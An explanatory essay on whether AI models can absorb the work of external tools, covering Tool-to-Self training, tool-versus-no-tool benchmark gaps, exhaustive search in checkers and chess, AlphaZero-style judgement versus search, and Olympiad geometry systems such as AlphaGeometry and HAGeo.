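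Their test starts with questions that the model gets wrong unaided but right once it receives the tool's output. For each of these, they shrink the image just as the model's own software does, enlarge it again, and run the tool on the blurred result. They then give this new output to the model. In symbols, a question is computation-bound if

model's answer given T(U(Φ(I))) = correct answer,

where I is the original image, Φ shrinks it, U enlarges it and T is the tool. If the answer is still right, the tool needed nothing that the model had not received, and was only processing it. If the answer is now wrong, the question is information-bound, because the tool had been drawing on detail in the original image.

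By this definition, the same tool can serve both computation-bound and information-bound tasks. Zooming in is computation-bound for a large street sign but information-bound for a tiny house number, though a higher input resolution can make the house number computation-bound too. The test can misclassify questions, because the encoder may lose detail that was still present in the shrunken image, and a tool built for sharp images may fail on a blurred one that contains enough information.

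To measure absorption, Cui and colleagues trained the same model on the same data four times with tools and four times without. Their internalisation rate is the share of tool-repairable questions that the model trained with tools answers correctly unaided but the model trained without tools gets wrong. This comparison is meant to remove the effect of practice, which explained most of the 70% in the crop-and-zoom study.

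On computation-bound questions, the rate peaked at about 0.19 roughly a quarter of the way through training, then fell to 0.14. On information-bound questions, it stayed near 0.02. The change between the two came where the decisive detail was about the size of one encoder patch, the small square of pixels the encoder handles as a unit. When the researchers raised the resolution of the information-bound images, the model learned to do the tools' work on them almost as well as on the computation-bound ones.

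The decline after the peak suggests that ordinary tool training does not reliably preserve what the model absorbs. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a model that can call the tool earns no extra reward for staying able to work without it. The tools' advantage also shrank, from a peak of 6.4 percentage points to 3.6.

The rate of 0.14 probably overstates absorption. It counts questions that only the tool-trained model got right, without subtracting those that only the other model got right. Two equally good models will disagree on some questions by chance, especially those near the limit of their ability. The 0.02 figure is not a fair measure of this chance disagreement, because both models fail nearly all the information-bound questions. Higher resolution makes those questions easier, which would also increase chance disagreement. The sharp difference between the two kinds of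 question supports the idea that missing information blocks absorption, but it does not show how much absorption ordinary training produces.

### How Tool-to-Self withdraws the tools

Cui and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and three specialist systems. GOT-OCR 2.0 reads text, DePlot converts a chart into a table, and Grounding DINO locates objects so that software can crop them. The method has five steps:

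1. Run the model without tools, then show it the tools' outputs for the questions it got wrong. Keep the questions that these outputs repair. Apply the test above, raise the resolution where that makes a question computation-bound, and discard questions that remain information-bound.
2. Have a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, arrange the repaired questions into worked examples that contain the requests and the tools' real outputs. Train the small model on 10,000 examples, so that it learns both to write the requests and to predict the outputs.
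3. Begin reinforcement learning with every tool call working normally. Over the first 500 of 600 rounds, steadily lower the chance that a call returns a real result, from one to zero. When a result does not arrive, the model has to write its own version and carry on from there.
4. Run the real tool anyway, out of the model's view, and compare its output with the prediction. The total reward is R = R_answer + 0.5 × R_match, where R_match measures how closely the predictions agree with the real outputs.
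5. Use the same model, with the real outputs in its input, as a teacher. Train the version without them to match the teacher's token probabilities, but only on questions that the teacher answers correctly.

Suppose a question about a bar chart asks in which year a company's sales peaked. DePlot would turn the chart into a table of years and values. By the end of training, the model has to write this table itself and find the peak in it, so the imagined tool output in effect becomes part of its chain of thought.

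Ordinary tool training omits the second step's practice in predicting a tool's outputs, because the model will never have to write them. For example, *From Collaboration to Capability* (2026) trains one small model to write the reasoning and code that used to come from several specialist language models. But the training targets exclude the results of running Python, which an external interpreter still produces.

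With the full method, the internalisation rate rose from 0.14 to 0.42. The rise is better evidence of absorption than the original 0.14 alone, since chance disagreement should affect both figures. Cui and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Version of the method | Internalisation rate | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.42 | 74.3 |
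| No reward for matching the real output | 0.30 | 73.0 |
| No distillation from the model with real outputs | 0.35 | 73.6 |
| Neither of these | 0.16 | 72.1 |
| No practice in predicting outputs before reinforcement learning | 0.18 | 71.5 |
| Tools withdrawn all at once, at round 250 | 0.27 | 72.5 |
| A cost for each tool call instead of gradual withdrawal | 0.13 | 71.9 |

The last row is relevant to the call penalties discussed earlier. A penalty discourages calls but doesn't help the model do the tool's work, and here it produced the least absorption of any version. Gradual withdrawal worked better because the model kept making requests and practised supplying the results.

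### Scores without the tools

The table shows the final model's score on each of the study's 13 benchmarks. It also shows the score of the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning without tools, and the best score on each benchmark among five 7-billion-parameter models that call tools. Higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Ordinary training, no tools | Tool-to-Self, no tools | Best of five models with tools |
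|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | Documents | 87.9 | 89.8 | 86.9 |
| ChartQA | Charts | 85.3 | 86.9 | 85.5 |
| OCRBench | Reading text | 75.1 | 81.2 | 88.2 |
| V* | Small details | 73.3 | 85.2 | 88.2 |
| HR-Bench 4K | High-resolution images | 74.2 | 75.5 | 77.9 |
| HR-Bench 8K | High-resolution images | 70.4 | 74.0 | 73.8 |
| MathVision | Mathematics with figures | 23.7 | 28.9 | 28.9 |
| AI2D | Diagrams | 78.6 | 81.5 | 81.0 |
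| ScienceQA | Science questions | 89.0 | 90.0 | 90.3 |
| GQA | Everyday scenes | 53.7 | 58.0 | 55.2 |
| MMBench | General image understanding | 87.9 | 89.9 | 89.6 |
| MME (own scale) | General image understanding | 2,420 | 2,500 | 2,375 |
| POPE | Whether an object is present | 86.8 | 88.9 | 88.1 |

Tool-to-Self improved on ordinary training on every benchmark. It also beat the best tool-using model on eight benchmarks and tied with it on one. It lost by 7 points on OCRBench, 3 on V*, 2.4 on HR-Bench 4K and 0.3 on ScienceQA. The distinction between information and computation predicts the losses on V* and HR-Bench 4K, because those benchmarks depend on details that may be lost when images are shrunk. Cui and colleagues suggest that the tools also supplied missing information on OCRBench.

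The tool-using models had different training data, so the last column is only a rough guide to what tools can add. A closer comparison would test the Tool-to-Self model with its tools switched back on. The largest gain over ordinary training, 11.9 points on V*, partly reflects the fact that ordinary training made the model worse. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 78.5 on V* before any of this training, and Tool-to-Self improved on that by only 6.7 points.

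The trained model still outperformed the starting model when both had up to 256 attempts at each question on DocVQA, MathVision and MME. This suggests that training added some ability, rather than just making the model quicker to find answers it could already reach.

The model ran 3.6 times faster without tools than with them. Absorption saved computation in this case, unlike in long multiplication, because GOT-OCR, DePlot and Grounding DINO are themselves neural networks, and each call to them also makes the main model process new input. A general network that takes over their work replaces one large set of learned calculations with another. There is no comparable saving from absorbing a calculator, which needs only a few hundred operations.

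This also limits how far the result applies to deterministic tools in general. Reading a chart tolerates small errors, and by the last 100 rounds the model's predicted outputs had an average similarity of 0.783 to the real ones. That was enough to help with many questions, but a calculator's answers have to be exact. The experiment fits Sutton's history of computer vision, in which general learned systems replaced specialised ones, but it does not test whether the same training could teach a model an exact procedure that has to work for inputs of any length.

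Cui and colleagues tested only one model size, 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so their results also don't show what happens at larger scale. A larger model would have more capacity to absorb the tools, but it might already read charts and text so well that the tools would correct few of its mistakes.

### Learning the manual instead of the tool

Some research on "internalising" tools trains a model to remember what the tools do, but the model still calls them. In *TInR*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to use thousands of tools without reading their descriptions in every prompt. They gave each tool a new token and trained the model to produce the token from the tool's documentation and the documentation from the token. They also trained it to turn users' instructions into calls, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for naming the right tools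 and filling in the right arguments.

After this training, the tools still run outside the model. TInR adds to the model only the knowledge of which tools exist and how to call them. If the weather service or the calculator went offline, the model could still write a call to it, but would be no better at producing the result itself than it was before the training.

Memorising the manuals helped on both familiar and less familiar data. On familiar data, the model got 74.1% of calls exactly right, compared with 62.7% for the best system that looked up the documentation. On data from outside its training sources, it got only 26.0% right, compared with 17.5% for the best system with documentation.

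*Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains small models on a fixed industrial tool catalogue so that prompts can omit the tool descriptions. It cites an earlier system, ToolGen, which gave each of more than 47,000 tools its own token.

This kind of learning strengthens the case for calling tools. In the multiplication example above, if the model memorised the calculator's description, a call would take about 100 tokens instead of 400, so working unaided would have to use even fewer tokens to be more efficient.

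### Scores with and without tools in frontier models

If general models are absorbing tools, the gap between their scores with and without tools should shrink from one generation to the next. Developers often publish both scores in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safety assessments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, has figures for that model and two earlier ones, Claude Fable 5 (card published June 9) and Claude Opus 5 (card published July 24).

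The benchmarks differ in what the tools can contribute. Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of subjects, and the models could use web search and code. For the other three benchmarks, they could run code in an environment that contained the original file, and they had a tool for cropping images. Chartography tests the reading of specialised charts, such as wind roses and survival curves. In BenchCAD, the model writes a program that reproduces a machine part shown in several pictures, and the score is the overlap between the reproduced shape and the original. GDP.pdf consists of professional tasks based on long documents.

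| Benchmark | Tools | Fable 5: without → with | Opus 5: without → with | Fable 5.1: without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (%) | Search and code | 57.8 → 63.8 | 56.6 → 63.6 | 60.9 → 65.0 |
| Chartography (%) | Code and cropping | 36.6 → 84.2 | 29.6 → 83.0 | 42.6 → 86.2 |
| BenchCAD (0 to 1) | Code and cropping | 0.376 → 0.675 | 0.366 → 0.821 | 0.437 → 0.843 |
| GDP.pdf (% of criteria met) | Code and cropping | 82.7 → 87.1 | 83.4 → 85.5 | 85.4 → 85.1 |

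Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are the fairest pair to compare because they belong to the same line of models. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, scores without tools rose on all four benchmarks. The gap between scores with and without tools narrowed on three benchmarks and widened on BenchCAD, though the reasons differ.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points. The published scores do not separate the effect of search from the effect of code. Fable 5.1 may have needed fewer searches because it had learned more facts, which would not show whether it could do a program's work.

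On GDP.pdf, the gap between the scores with and without tools disappeared, but only 2.7 points of the change came from a better unaided score. The other 2 points came from a lower score with tools, which is not evidence of absorption.

Chartography shows by far the largest gap between scores with and without tools, and it shrank from 47.6 to 43.6 percentage points. But the score with tools was already above 80%, which left it little room to rise. Comparing the share of errors that tools removed avoids this problem. That share was 75% for Fable 5 and 76% for both Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, so by this measure the models depended on tools as much in September as in June. The benchmark also has only 100 tasks, so a four-point change could depend on which charts were included.

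On BenchCAD, by contrast, Fable 5.1's score rose more with tools (by 0.168) than without them (by 0.061). Anthropic attributes much of the benefit of tools to the model's ability to check its intermediate results visually. The model can build the part, look at it and correct the program. A better model can make better use of this feedback, so improving the model may make its tools more valuable.

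Even the benchmarks without web search do not isolate computation completely, because a program can open the original chart at full resolution and measure a line's position to the nearest pixel, while the model alone receives only what its encoder retains. Cui and colleagues' test would help separate the effect of computation from that of resolution. If code worked just as well on the shrunken charts, most of the gap on Chartography would come from computation that a model could in principle learn. If it worked much worse, better training alone would not close the gap, and the model would need a higher-resolution input.

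These three models cover less than three months at one company, too short a period to establish a trend. A newer model followed in November, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among its improvements, so scores on charts without tools may well have risen again. For now, using tools is also often cheaper. On Chartography, Anthropic found that letting a model crop and analyse the image with code could be significantly more cost-effective than having it reason for longer without tools.

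## When exhaustive search makes judgement unnecessary

Reading a chart takes judgement, which a general network can learn from specialist networks. Some choices need no judgement, because a program can try every option and keep the best. A general model cannot choose better than such a program, however capable it becomes, so it could only absorb the program by doing the same calculation itself.

### The conditions

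Exhaustive search means trying or ruling out every possible option, so that none escapes. It settles a choice when five conditions hold:

1. The options are finite, and a program can list them all.
2. The rules are exact, or a simulator (a program that computes what would happen from stated rules) reproduces them exactly.
3. The people concerned agree on a test that scores every outcome.
4. The available computation covers every option, or a proof shows that none of the rest can be the best.
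5. Any chance events have known probabilities.

The program then calculates the score v(a) of each option a and returns the option a* for which

v(a*) ≥ v(a) for every a on the list.

An adviser with perfect judgement could only name an option from the same list, and none scores higher than the one the search found. If the outcome depends on chance, v(a) is the average score over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

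Sturtevant and Ota (2018), in *Exhaustive and Semi-Exhaustive Procedural Content Generation*, use exhaustive search to create puzzles for computer games. Their basic program turns the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on into puzzles, scores each one and keeps the best so far. Unlike random sampling, it works through the numbers in a fixed order without repetition. A program that draws 3.5 billion times at random from 3.5 billion options has a 37% chance of missing the best one. Cutting that chance to 1% would take about 16 billion draws, and the user still would not know whether the program had found the best option. Exhaustive search finds the best option and also establishes that it is the best, according to Red Hat's *Exhaustive Search*, a manual for planning software.

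### How quickly the options multiply

A robot with three choices at each of 20 steps has 3²⁰ possible routes, or about 3.5 billion. A computer that checks one route per microsecond can check them all in about an hour, and each extra step triples the time.

| Steps | Routes | Time at one microsecond each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.06 seconds |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 58 minutes |
| 30 | 206 trillion | 6.5 years |
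| 40 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 385,000 years |

A computer a hundred times as fast, roughly the gain Sutton expects from a decade of cheaper computation, could search only about four steps further in the same time. Chance events make the search grow faster. If the roll of a die also affected each step, the program would have to follow 18 continuations from each step instead of three, and searching 20 steps would take about 400 billion years.

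### Discarding options safely

A program can rule out many options without scoring each one. Suppose it is searching for the shortest route and has already found one of 100 km. If another route has reached 105 km after five of its 20 steps, every way of finishing it is too long. With three choices at each remaining step, that one comparison rules out 3¹⁵ routes, or about 14 million. This method, called branch and bound, is still exact because it discards only routes that cannot be the shortest.

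Red Hat warns in its manual that pruning only delays the point at which the search becomes too slow, because the number of cases still grows exponentially. In its tests on placing n queens on an n-by-n chessboard so that none attacks another, that point came at a few dozen queens. Red Hat calls exhaustive search mostly useless for real planning problems. That is too sweeping as a general rule, because the size of problem a search can handle depends on how much its proofs rule out.

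Alpha-beta pruning applies the same idea to two-player games. Suppose White has found a move that guarantees a draw. If Black has a winning reply to some other move, White can drop that move without looking at Black's other replies. In the best case, the program has to examine only about the square root of the number of positions in the full search. For a game with three moves at each of 40 turns, that cuts the search from 385,000 years to about an hour. To reach the best case, the program has to look at the strongest moves first, but poor judgement about the order only slows the search and does not change the answer.

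Chess programs also use shortcuts that lack this guarantee. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes several in Stockfish, the leading open-source chess program. One assumes that passing the turn would be worse than moving, which is false in positions where every possible move weakens the player's position. A search that uses such shortcuts may examine hundreds of millions of positions and still overlook the best move.

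### How checkers was solved

Checkers, or draughts on an 8-by-8 board, has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that the game ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. This was a weak solution, meaning a strategy that guarantees at least a draw from the starting position. A strong solution would give the correct result for every position.

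The proof worked from both ends of the game. Working backwards, a program first listed every position with one piece, where the side with the piece has won. It then took every position with two pieces and followed the moves until they led to a one-piece position or repeated. It continued up to ten pieces and stored the results of 39 trillion positions in 237 gigabytes. Computing the tables for eight pieces took from 1989 to 1996, but only a month when repeated in 2001.

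Meanwhile, other programs searched forwards from the start of the game. Players must capture when they can, so most lines of play soon reach a ten-piece position, for which the result was already known. The researchers used estimates from Chinook, their own champion-level checkers program, to decide which positions to examine next. They first built a proof that treated any high enough estimate as a win, then raised the threshold step by step until the proof contained no estimates. They also started the search with a line of play from the human literature, which saved time but wasn't essential.

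The forward search examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that without the tables, the search would have needed about 10²¹, even under very optimistic assumptions, while tables alone would have had to cover all 5 × 10²⁰ of the game's positions. By combining the two, they proved the result while examining fewer than one in a million of those positions.

Other games have since been solved. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that chess on a 5-by-5 board is a draw, with a proof short enough for a person to check. *Othello is Solved* (2023) reports that Othello is also a draw and speculates that chess could be solved next. But chess is vastly bigger, with 10⁴⁷ positions according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on learning in games. At 500 million positions a second, a computer would need about 6 × 10³⁰ years to visit each one once. A proof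 could skip nearly all of them, as in checkers, but there could still be far too many left to search.

### Chess endgame tables

Chess programs can already play perfectly near the end of a game by looking up results in tables that programmers compute backwards from checkmate. To build a table, a program first marks every checkmate as a loss for the player to move. A position is then a win if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. The program repeats these two steps until it finds no new wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to endings with fewer pieces, so the program needs the tables for those endings first.

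The tables now cover every ending with up to seven pieces, including the kings, except for the rare positions where castling is still possible. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free set, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* on the chess site Lichess. There are about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ legal positions with seven pieces and 3.8 × 10¹⁶ with eight.

Part of the eight-piece set is also available. According to Lichess' *Op1*, a set of tables by Marc Bourzutschky covers most positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn stand in each other's way on the same file. Neither pawn can promote (reach the far end of the board and become a stronger piece) until a capture occurs. Such positions make up only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach. The tables still take up about 69 terabytes. They settle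 positions that occupied analysts for decades, such as one from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match, in which only one move holds the draw.

Lichess sees no prospect yet of a full set of eight-piece tablebases. De Man has written a program that could in principle generate one on ordinary hardware, but he does not expect the full set before the end of 2030, as he writes under the name syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*. Even a full set would cover only positions with up to eight pieces, and a chess game starts with 32.

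Perfect knowledge of the endgame hardly affects how well the best program plays. In a forum test reported in *Tablebase suggestion*, Stockfish played 50,000 fast games against a copy of itself that could consult the six-piece tables. The difference was about one Elo point, which is within the margin of error. For comparison, a lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of about 64%. The tables guarantee the right result in positions where Stockfish's own search is already nearly always good enough.

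### Chess beyond the tables

In the rest of the game, a program doesn't have enough computation to search every line of play to the end. It has to stop somewhere and estimate who is winning, which takes judgement.

Deep Blue based this estimate on hand-made features. Stockfish did much the same in 2016, adding up scores for features such as material, king safety and pawn structure, with weights that programmers had tuned partly by hand.

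AlphaZero learned its estimates by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. Its network takes a position and produces a probability p for each move and a value v, which predicts the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search explores moves that the network rates highly, while giving some preference to those it has tried less often. The share of visits to each move, π, is usually a better guide than the network's first guess. Training therefore adjusts the network to reduce

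(z − v)² − π · log p,

where z is the actual result of the game. (The full formula also has a term that keeps the network's weights small.) The network thus learns to predict what the search would have chosen, and the improved network then guides a better search.

In 2017, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million. The two ran on different hardware, so the match was not a clean comparison of methods, but it showed that a much smaller search could win with better judgement. The same method, trained separately for each game, also beat leading programs at shogi and Go.

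In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tried to absorb the chess engine Stockfish 16 into a network, to see how well it could play without any search. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the 15.3 billion scores. To play, the network rates every legal move and picks the one with the highest rating.

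The table shows the results of a tournament Ruoss and colleagues ran between several programs. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method. The last column gives the share of chess puzzles for which each program found the whole solution.

| Program | Search | Elo | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network | None | 2299 | 95.4 |
| AlphaZero, value network | None | 1992 | 82.0 |
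| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6 |
| Leela, value network | None | 2418 | 95.9 |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6 |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8 |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100.0 |

The network also reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. But it was 412 points below the version of Stockfish used to train it, and would score only about 9% against it. Doubling the network's size from 136 million parameters added 40 points, so larger networks might close more of the gap. Ruoss and colleagues suspect a better design may also be necessary.

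Part of the weakness comes from missing information, which more training would not fix. The network receives the current position but not the earlier moves, so it cannot detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw.

### Where engines stand in 2026

Stockfish now relies on learned judgement. Its team removed the last hand-made evaluation in version 16.1 (2024), and a small neural network now evaluates each position. The network is designed to run very fast, so the search can still go deep. On the most powerful hardware, version 18 examines more than 500 million positions a second, according to its developers' January 2026 announcement. It is stronger than any human even on old hardware.

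*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that the chess programs Stockfish and Leela were rated 3652 and 3444 in April 2026 on the Computer Chess Rating Lists, which volunteers compile from long series of games. Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated human player, was rated 2839 in September 2025, according to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025). The human and computer ratings come from separate pools of players, so the difference between them is only a rough measure of the gap in strength.

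Stockfish also won the Top Chess Engine Championship that ended in April 2026, beating a newer program, Reckless, by 59 points to 41 (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*). It was Stockfish's twelfth season title in a row. Its lead is smaller in some other forms of chess. For a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Reckless 4101 points, Stockfish 18 4093 and Leela 4080, all within the margins of error. Stockfish 19 had just come out and was not yet on those lists. Its developers measured a gain of up to 44 points over version 18.

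Stockfish's history supports Brooker's suggestion about learned guidance inside a tool. Learning replaced human chess knowledge in the evaluation, but Stockfish still searches. A network from its rival Leela rescored the hundreds of billions of positions used to train Stockfish 19. Through this training, a small network fast enough to use in a deep search learned some of the judgement of a large, slow one.

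General language models have been much weaker at chess than engines. In April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported no known model that had reached competition strength by reasoning in words. A model that needs a strong move should call an engine, even though the engine's answer is itself an estimate.

### How judgement and search replace each other

In the tournament, search added 478 points to AlphaZero's value network and 440 to Leela's. But Leela's value network without search came within 52 points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations, so better judgement made up for nearly all of the missing search.

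Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the exchange rate in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. He used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 and varied how much each one searched before a move. On the largest board, ten times as much computation in training allowed a player to use about 15 times less per move at the same strength. In symbols,

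computation per move ∝ (computation in training)^−1.18.

Training happens once, but search uses compute at every move. A program that will play millions of games should therefore get more of its strength from training. More training can reduce the need for search until the program no longer looks ahead at all.

Jones's best networks matched a program that plays 9-by-9 Hex perfectly. That result, over 128 games, is strong evidence of skill but does not prove that a network will choose correctly in every position. The training needed for perfect play also grew about sevenfold each time the side of the board grew by one cell. At one extreme of the trade-off between judgement and search, an endgame table provides perfect judgement and needs no search when a player looks up a move, while at the other, a complete search to the end of the game needs no judgement.

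### What goes wrong when a condition fails

Chess engines need judgement because they lack the computation for a complete search. If another condition fails, extra computation may not help.

If a program compares 1,000 equally good options using a simulator whose scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring option will look about 3.2 points better than it is, on average. With 3.5 billion options, the overestimate grows to about 6.3 points, because a longer list is more likely to include a very large error in an option's favour. This is a particular danger with physical simulators that only approximate the world.

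An endgame table can be exact and still be computed for the wrong objective. Under tournament rules, a player can claim a draw after both sides have made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The new eight-piece tables count the moves to checkmate, a capture or a promotion and ignore this rule, so they can list a forced win for a position that would be a draw in a tournament. The seven-piece tables account for the rule. Lichess displays a warning where the rule could change the result.

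The same tables show how leaving out an option can cause errors. A pawn that reaches the far end of the board nearly always becomes a queen, but it may become a rook, bishop or knight instead. For one type of eight-piece ending, a program that allows only queens needs eight tables of other eight-piece endings instead of 175. But in a few positions one of the lesser pieces is the only correct choice, and the program would get those positions wrong however carefully it searched the moves it allows.

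In games with hidden information, a program may have to search over probabilities instead of single moves. Rock-paper-scissors has three moves, exact rules and an agreed score, but no move is best, because each loses to one of the others and neither player sees the other's choice in time. The safest plan is to choose at random, giving each move an equal chance, and a program can calculate such plans for small games. A program could do better against an opponent who favours rock, but it would need information about the opponent that is not in the rules. Similarly, a program can list all six results of a loaded die but cannot average them correctly without knowing how likely each one is.

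### Who states the problem

In most of these cases the search does what its programmers specified, and the mistake is in the specification. Exhaustive search therefore removes the need for judgement in choosing an option, but people still need judgement to decide which options to list, which rules to include and how to score the results.

This part can require considerable insight. Bourzutschky's tables are feasible because he picked a small set of positions that come up often in practice. Only a capture can lead out of that set, so a program can solve it without the rest of the eight-piece endings. Sturtevant and Ota's puzzles required a different kind of judgement. In *Fling!*, a game about knocking pieces off a board, a program can check all 35.6 billion ways to place ten pieces. Requiring a puzzle to have only one solution leaves about 15 million. Choosing a few dozen good ones takes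 further judgement about what players enjoy.

General models can already formulate some problems precisely enough for exhaustive search. One did so with the polygon question in Lin and Xu's experiments, but that question was precise to begin with. The university with 200 exams to schedule might not mention that two of its buildings are an hour apart. If the model does not prompt for this detail, the solver can return a timetable that satisfies every stated rule but sends a student to both buildings in the same hour.

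The solver cannot detect this omission. The model can reduce the risk by testing its statement of the problem on small cases with known answers, or by asking the user what is wrong with a draft timetable. Similarly, geometry programs for Olympiad problems sometimes rely on someone to suggest a useful extra point or line.

Larger models could plausibly take over the work of stating problems, because it depends on understanding what people want and writing it down precisely. That would fulfil the prediction about tool choice, but not Sutton's aim of a system that discovers the rules for itself, because people can supply the rules in chess and timetabling.

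## Olympiad mathematics with and without symbolic engines

Geometry problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) often require the solver to add a point or line that the question does not mention. The IMO is a yearly contest for school students, who write six proofs, each worth seven points, in two sessions of four and a half hours. Since 2024, AI researchers have attempted its problems with a neural network and an exact program together, with an exact program alone, and with a general model alone. Comparing the results helps to show how much each part contributes.

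### A network that suggests points to an engine

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a small language model with a symbolic engine, a program that derives new statements from known ones by fixed rules. For example, to prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, the engine first derives everything it can from the given facts, but doesn't reach the conclusion. The language model then adds a new point D, the midpoint of BC, and the engine runs again. Now BD = DC, so the triangles ABD and ACD have three matching sides, and their angles at B and C must be equal. On harder problems, the model and the engine alternate until the engine reaches the conclusion or the system hits its search limit.

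The engine has two parts. One applies rules of the form "if these statements hold, so does this one". The other writes facts about angles, ratios and distances as linear equations and solves them together. For example, if a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, then a + c equals both 2b and 2d, so b = d. The two parts exchange results until neither produces anything new, which usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

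The network learned without any human proofs. Trinh and colleagues generated random diagrams, had the engine derive all it could, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. Some proofs used points that weren't needed to construct the objects in the conclusion, and these proofs gave the network examples of useful points to add. Running 100,000 processor workers for 72 hours produced 100 million different theorems with proofs, 9 million of which used such extra points. Learning to predict the engine's own deductions also helped the network choose points. Without this training, the system solved 21 of the 30 test problems instead of 25.

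These 30 problems come from IMO contests between 2000 and 2022. The engine alone solved 14 of them, and 18 with human-written rules of thumb for adding extra points. GPT-4, asked to write complete proofs, solved none. Wu's method, which turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations, can in principle decide all 30. It solved only ten with a limit of 48 hours per problem, because exhaustive methods like this need more computation than the limit allowed.

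In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) improved almost every part of AlphaGeometry. They extended the language in which it states problems to cover moving points and linear equations, so it could express 88% of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%. They also rewrote the engine. To find similar triangles, it now calculates a code for the shape of every triangle and looks for repeats, instead of comparing triangles with one another. On 25 problems that need extra points, the average running time fell from 1,180 seconds to 3.4.

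The new networks use the architecture of Google's Gemini models and were trained on about 300 million generated theorems. Before suggesting a point, they receive the facts the engine has derived, the facts it could derive if the conclusion were true, and other facts that hold numerically in the diagram. Several searches run at once and share the facts they prove.

AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of 50 problems drawn from every IMO geometry problem in a 25-year period, with some split in two. Its predecessor solved 27, and an average gold medallist would solve about 41. At the 2024 contest, AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem within 30 seconds of receiving a translated version. It did so by adding a single point, which created two useful pairs of similar triangles.

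Even with these networks, the system depended on trying many suggestions. The engine alone solved 16 of the 50 problems, and the full system solved another 26 by adding extra points. Using only a network's most likely suggestion, without a search, it solved two of those 26. With 32 varied suggestions, it solved nine.

### An engine without a network

If so much depends on the number of attempts, a fast enough engine might not need a neural network. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* with HAGeo, a system that runs entirely on ordinary processors.

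HAGeo also starts by having an engine derive everything it can. If this fails, the program calculates the coordinates of the points in the diagram and looks for coincidences, such as three lines meeting at one point or the midpoint of a segment lying on a seemingly unrelated circle. Such a coincidence often reflects a fact that could help the proof. The program lists the points it finds, along with some random constructions, and picks from the list at random. It does this six times, then runs the engine again with all the additions. If there is still no proof, it starts over with a new selection, up to 4,096 times.

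The table compares the systems on the same 30 problems.

| Engine | Source of extra points | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | None | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry | Rules of thumb from earlier programs | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | Network | 25 (24 valid) |
| HAGeo | None | 15 |
| HAGeo | Random constructions | 25 |
| HAGeo | Coincidences in the diagram | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Several networks | 30 |

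The count of 24 valid proofs comes from Duan and colleagues, who found that AlphaGeometry's published proof of a 2020 problem assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. They suspect a programming mistake. A deterministic program can repeat such a mistake every time, so they had an IMO gold medallist check HAGeo's proofs by hand.

Random points did as well as a trained network, but Duan and colleagues also changed the engine, so the result doesn't show that the network's suggestions were no better than random. On their machine, the new engine takes an average of 1.75 seconds per problem, while AlphaGeometry's takes 42.77. At those speeds, 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 problems would take a 64-core machine about 23 hours with the old engine and less than an hour with the new one. The new engine can also prove that two differently named points are the same, which AlphaGeometry's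 cannot. To isolate the value of the network, researchers would have to connect it to the faster engine and give it the same number of attempts.

The comparison shows that the network was less necessary than the 2024 study made it look. The strongest alternative in that study used fixed templates with a slow engine and solved seven fewer problems than the network. As in chess and Hex, more search could make up for weaker judgement.

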